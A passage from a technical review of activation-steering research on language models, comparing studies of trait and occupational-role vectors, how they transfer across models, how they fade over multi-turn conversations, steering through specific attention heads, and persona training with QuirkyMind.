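Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and the steered trait score was −0.045. But they measured the distance between the groups without dividing by the spread, so both cases above would count as a separation of 4. They may not have measured activations at all, because they first describe separation as a difference between mean activations, then as a difference in trait expression between the two sets of training answers.

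The two studies also measured different outcomes. Braun and colleagues measured how far steering moved the model's preference between two options. Bas and Novak measured how strongly a written answer showed the trait after steering, without subtracting the unsteered model's score. A model that is agreeable by default would score well even with a useless agreeableness vector. The two results don't really contradict each other. Braun and colleagues' measures look more promising, but they tested them on only one model.

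Llama's occupational vectors barely steered the model, even though they were reproducible and distinct from one another. This result doesn't test Braun and colleagues' geometric explanation, because Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared averages over many questions, and an average can be very stable even when the individual differences point in scattered directions. They also measured the separation between roles, such as lawyer and professor, not between a role and its absence. To test the explanation on Llama, researchers would need to compare each question's difference with the role's average.

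Prompt format changes the steering vector a lot but has little effect on how well it steers. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which varied the instructions, the worked examples and whether the prompt already contained the answer. Similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others. Several directions may produce the same behaviour, so two research groups could find different vectors for the role of lawyer without either being wrong.

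### From one model to another

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends much more on the behaviour than on the model. The rank correlation of steerability between their two models was 0.77. Role steering has not followed this pattern, since the occupational vectors that worked on Qwen had little effect on Llama.

These findings can both be true. If three behaviours have steerabilities of 10, 20 and 30 in one model and 1, 2 and 3 in another, the rank correlation is perfect, but steering is ten times weaker in the second model. A high correlation helps researchers guess which behaviours will be easiest to steer in a new model, but not whether steering will be strong enough to use.

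Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that results varied widely between them. They studied methods for facts and simple tasks, not roles. One method, function vectors, is meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. Researchers run the model on examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and add up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most. They then add the resulting vector to the model's activations while it answers without examples.

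Da Silva and colleagues counted how often a vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the model had with five examples:

| Method | Combinations of model and task |
|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 35% |

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Searching for better settings helped a lot, so some reported failures of steering may have come from using the wrong layer or strength. Even the best settings met the target only about half the time, and the researchers found no feature of a model's design that explained the differences. One success on Qwen or Llama is therefore weak evidence that steering will work on another model.

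### Steering over many turns

A vector that works in one answer can still fail later in a conversation. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found in their 30-turn test that occupational roles fade under steering too. They cite *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that steering the residual stream gets less effective over ten turns.

Xenos and colleagues tested 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered the model towards five concepts, then asked follow-up questions that didn't mention the subject. An answer passed if it expressed the concept and was fluent.

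| Method | First answer | Twentieth answer |
|---|---|---|
| Their filtered steering method | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT, another steering method | 52% | 37% |
| Standard vector addition | 36% | 10% |

Standard addition fell into loops of repeated text, and the filtered method had a milder form of the same problem. The share of the filtered method's answers that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so its decline came entirely from less fluent writing. Steering can evidently keep a model expressing a concept even after its writing has deteriorated. The researchers chose each method's settings based on its first answers, and somewhat weaker steering might have held up better in later ones.

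This is better evidence for steering in long conversations than the occupational test provided, but keeping to a concept is easier than keeping to a job. A model can pass by mentioning the concept in every answer, while playing a lawyer requires it to decide what matters in each new question.

*DIAL* (2026) suggests that steering may fade because its method learns from single answers. In a conversation of ten requests, the method scored 0.75 on the tenth, compared with 0.16 without steering. On the second to tenth requests, it scored 0.65 lower than when the same requests were asked separately. When the researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 across all ten turns.

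Role vectors might benefit from the same change. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built theirs from first answers only, so the vectors may fit the activations at the start of a conversation better than those at turn 30. Researchers could instead collect some of the answers partway through long conversations. *DIAL*'s requests were about concepts, so it is unclear how much this would improve role vectors.

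Steering has also shown some promise in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B in conversations about dishonesty and dismissiveness. In the Qwen tests, which lasted five turns for dishonesty and ten for dismissiveness, the measured traits stayed steadier with steering than without it. However, these are traits rather than roles, and ten turns is short for a chatbot with an assigned role.

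### Moving the intervention to a few attention heads

Several of these failures involve damaged text. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the damage by steering a smaller part of the model. Each layer's attention has several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. The researchers suspected that a vector taken from the whole stream also amplifies unrelated information.

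To find a better place to steer, the researchers built vectors for six traits (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness) at many points inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A trait's direction in the residual stream changed sharply after one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama, and then stayed about the same. They scored each head in that layer by the dot product between its contribution to the trait and the sum of all the heads' contributions. For example, if three heads contribute (3, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), the sum is (4, 0) and their scores are 12, 4 and 0.

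Three heads in each model scored highest for every trait. In Qwen, switching off the high-scoring heads sharply reduced the traits that a prompt had induced, while switching off random heads did not. Izawa and colleagues then compared steering the three heads with steering the usual place in the residual stream. They measured the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For adding humour to Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7 and steering the residual stream reached 17.8.

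Steering the heads came first in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, across the six traits, each added in some tests and suppressed in others. The three exceptions on Llama were all attempts to add a harmful trait. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, while steering the residual stream just after the attention layer scored 56.3.

The experiment also showed that ordinary benchmarks can miss damaged text. For five of the six traits, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the answers had become incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test fell only after coherence had begun to collapse. Lu and colleagues used similar benchmarks to show that activation capping does little harm, so it would be worth having a judge rate the coherence of capped answers too.

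Steering the three heads probably wouldn't be enough to make a model play a whole occupation. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads because they mainly affect style, with little effect on facts or on following instructions. Steering them towards a lawyer might therefore give the model a lawyer's tone without making it look for the risky clause in a contract. The researchers didn't test any jobs, and their main experiments scored separate answers, not conversations. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found such heads in several layers, so developers may have more of them to find and steer.

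### Training a persona to resist drift

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, trained the model's persona instead of adding a fixed vector. Their method, QuirkyMind, learns a few soft prompts (extra input vectors) and small additions to the model's weights. It is meant for personas whose opinions don't fit the stereotype, such as a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. A model playing this activist tends to revert to the stereotypical answer.

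Training alternates between two steps. One makes the model's internal state resemble the person's true answer more than the other options, by minimising

L = −log [exp(s(true answer)) / Σ exp(s(each option))]

where s measures similarity. If there are two options and the similarities are 2 and 0, the true answer's share is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are equal, its share is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. The other step trains the soft prompts to make the model write the person's answer.

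Chu and colleagues tested it on answers to American opinion surveys. Accuracy was the share of questions on which the model chose the same option as the real respondent:

| Model | Prompt only | One earlier exchange | QuirkyMind, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.1% | 34.5% | 37.6% |
| Mistral 8B | 27.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |

These are real gains, but they don't show that a persona lasts longer. The columns differ in both training and context, and the researchers didn't track accuracy turn by turn within a long conversation.

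The gains are also uneven. Llama's accuracy on politics rose from 13.8% to 48.4%, which accounts for about 40% of its overall improvement, while its accuracy on religion fell slightly. All three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics with only a prompt, probably because they chose the same option almost every time. Part of the improvement may come from disrupting that pattern.

The personas were survey respondents, not people doing a job. Chu and colleagues also tried PersonaChat, where each persona is a short list of mostly unsurprising facts. Standard fine-tuning reached 99.9% accuracy there and QuirkyMind 97.6%, though QuirkyMind's writing was more varied. Lawyer and code reviewer are also fairly conventional roles, so standard fine-tuning might be enough for them.
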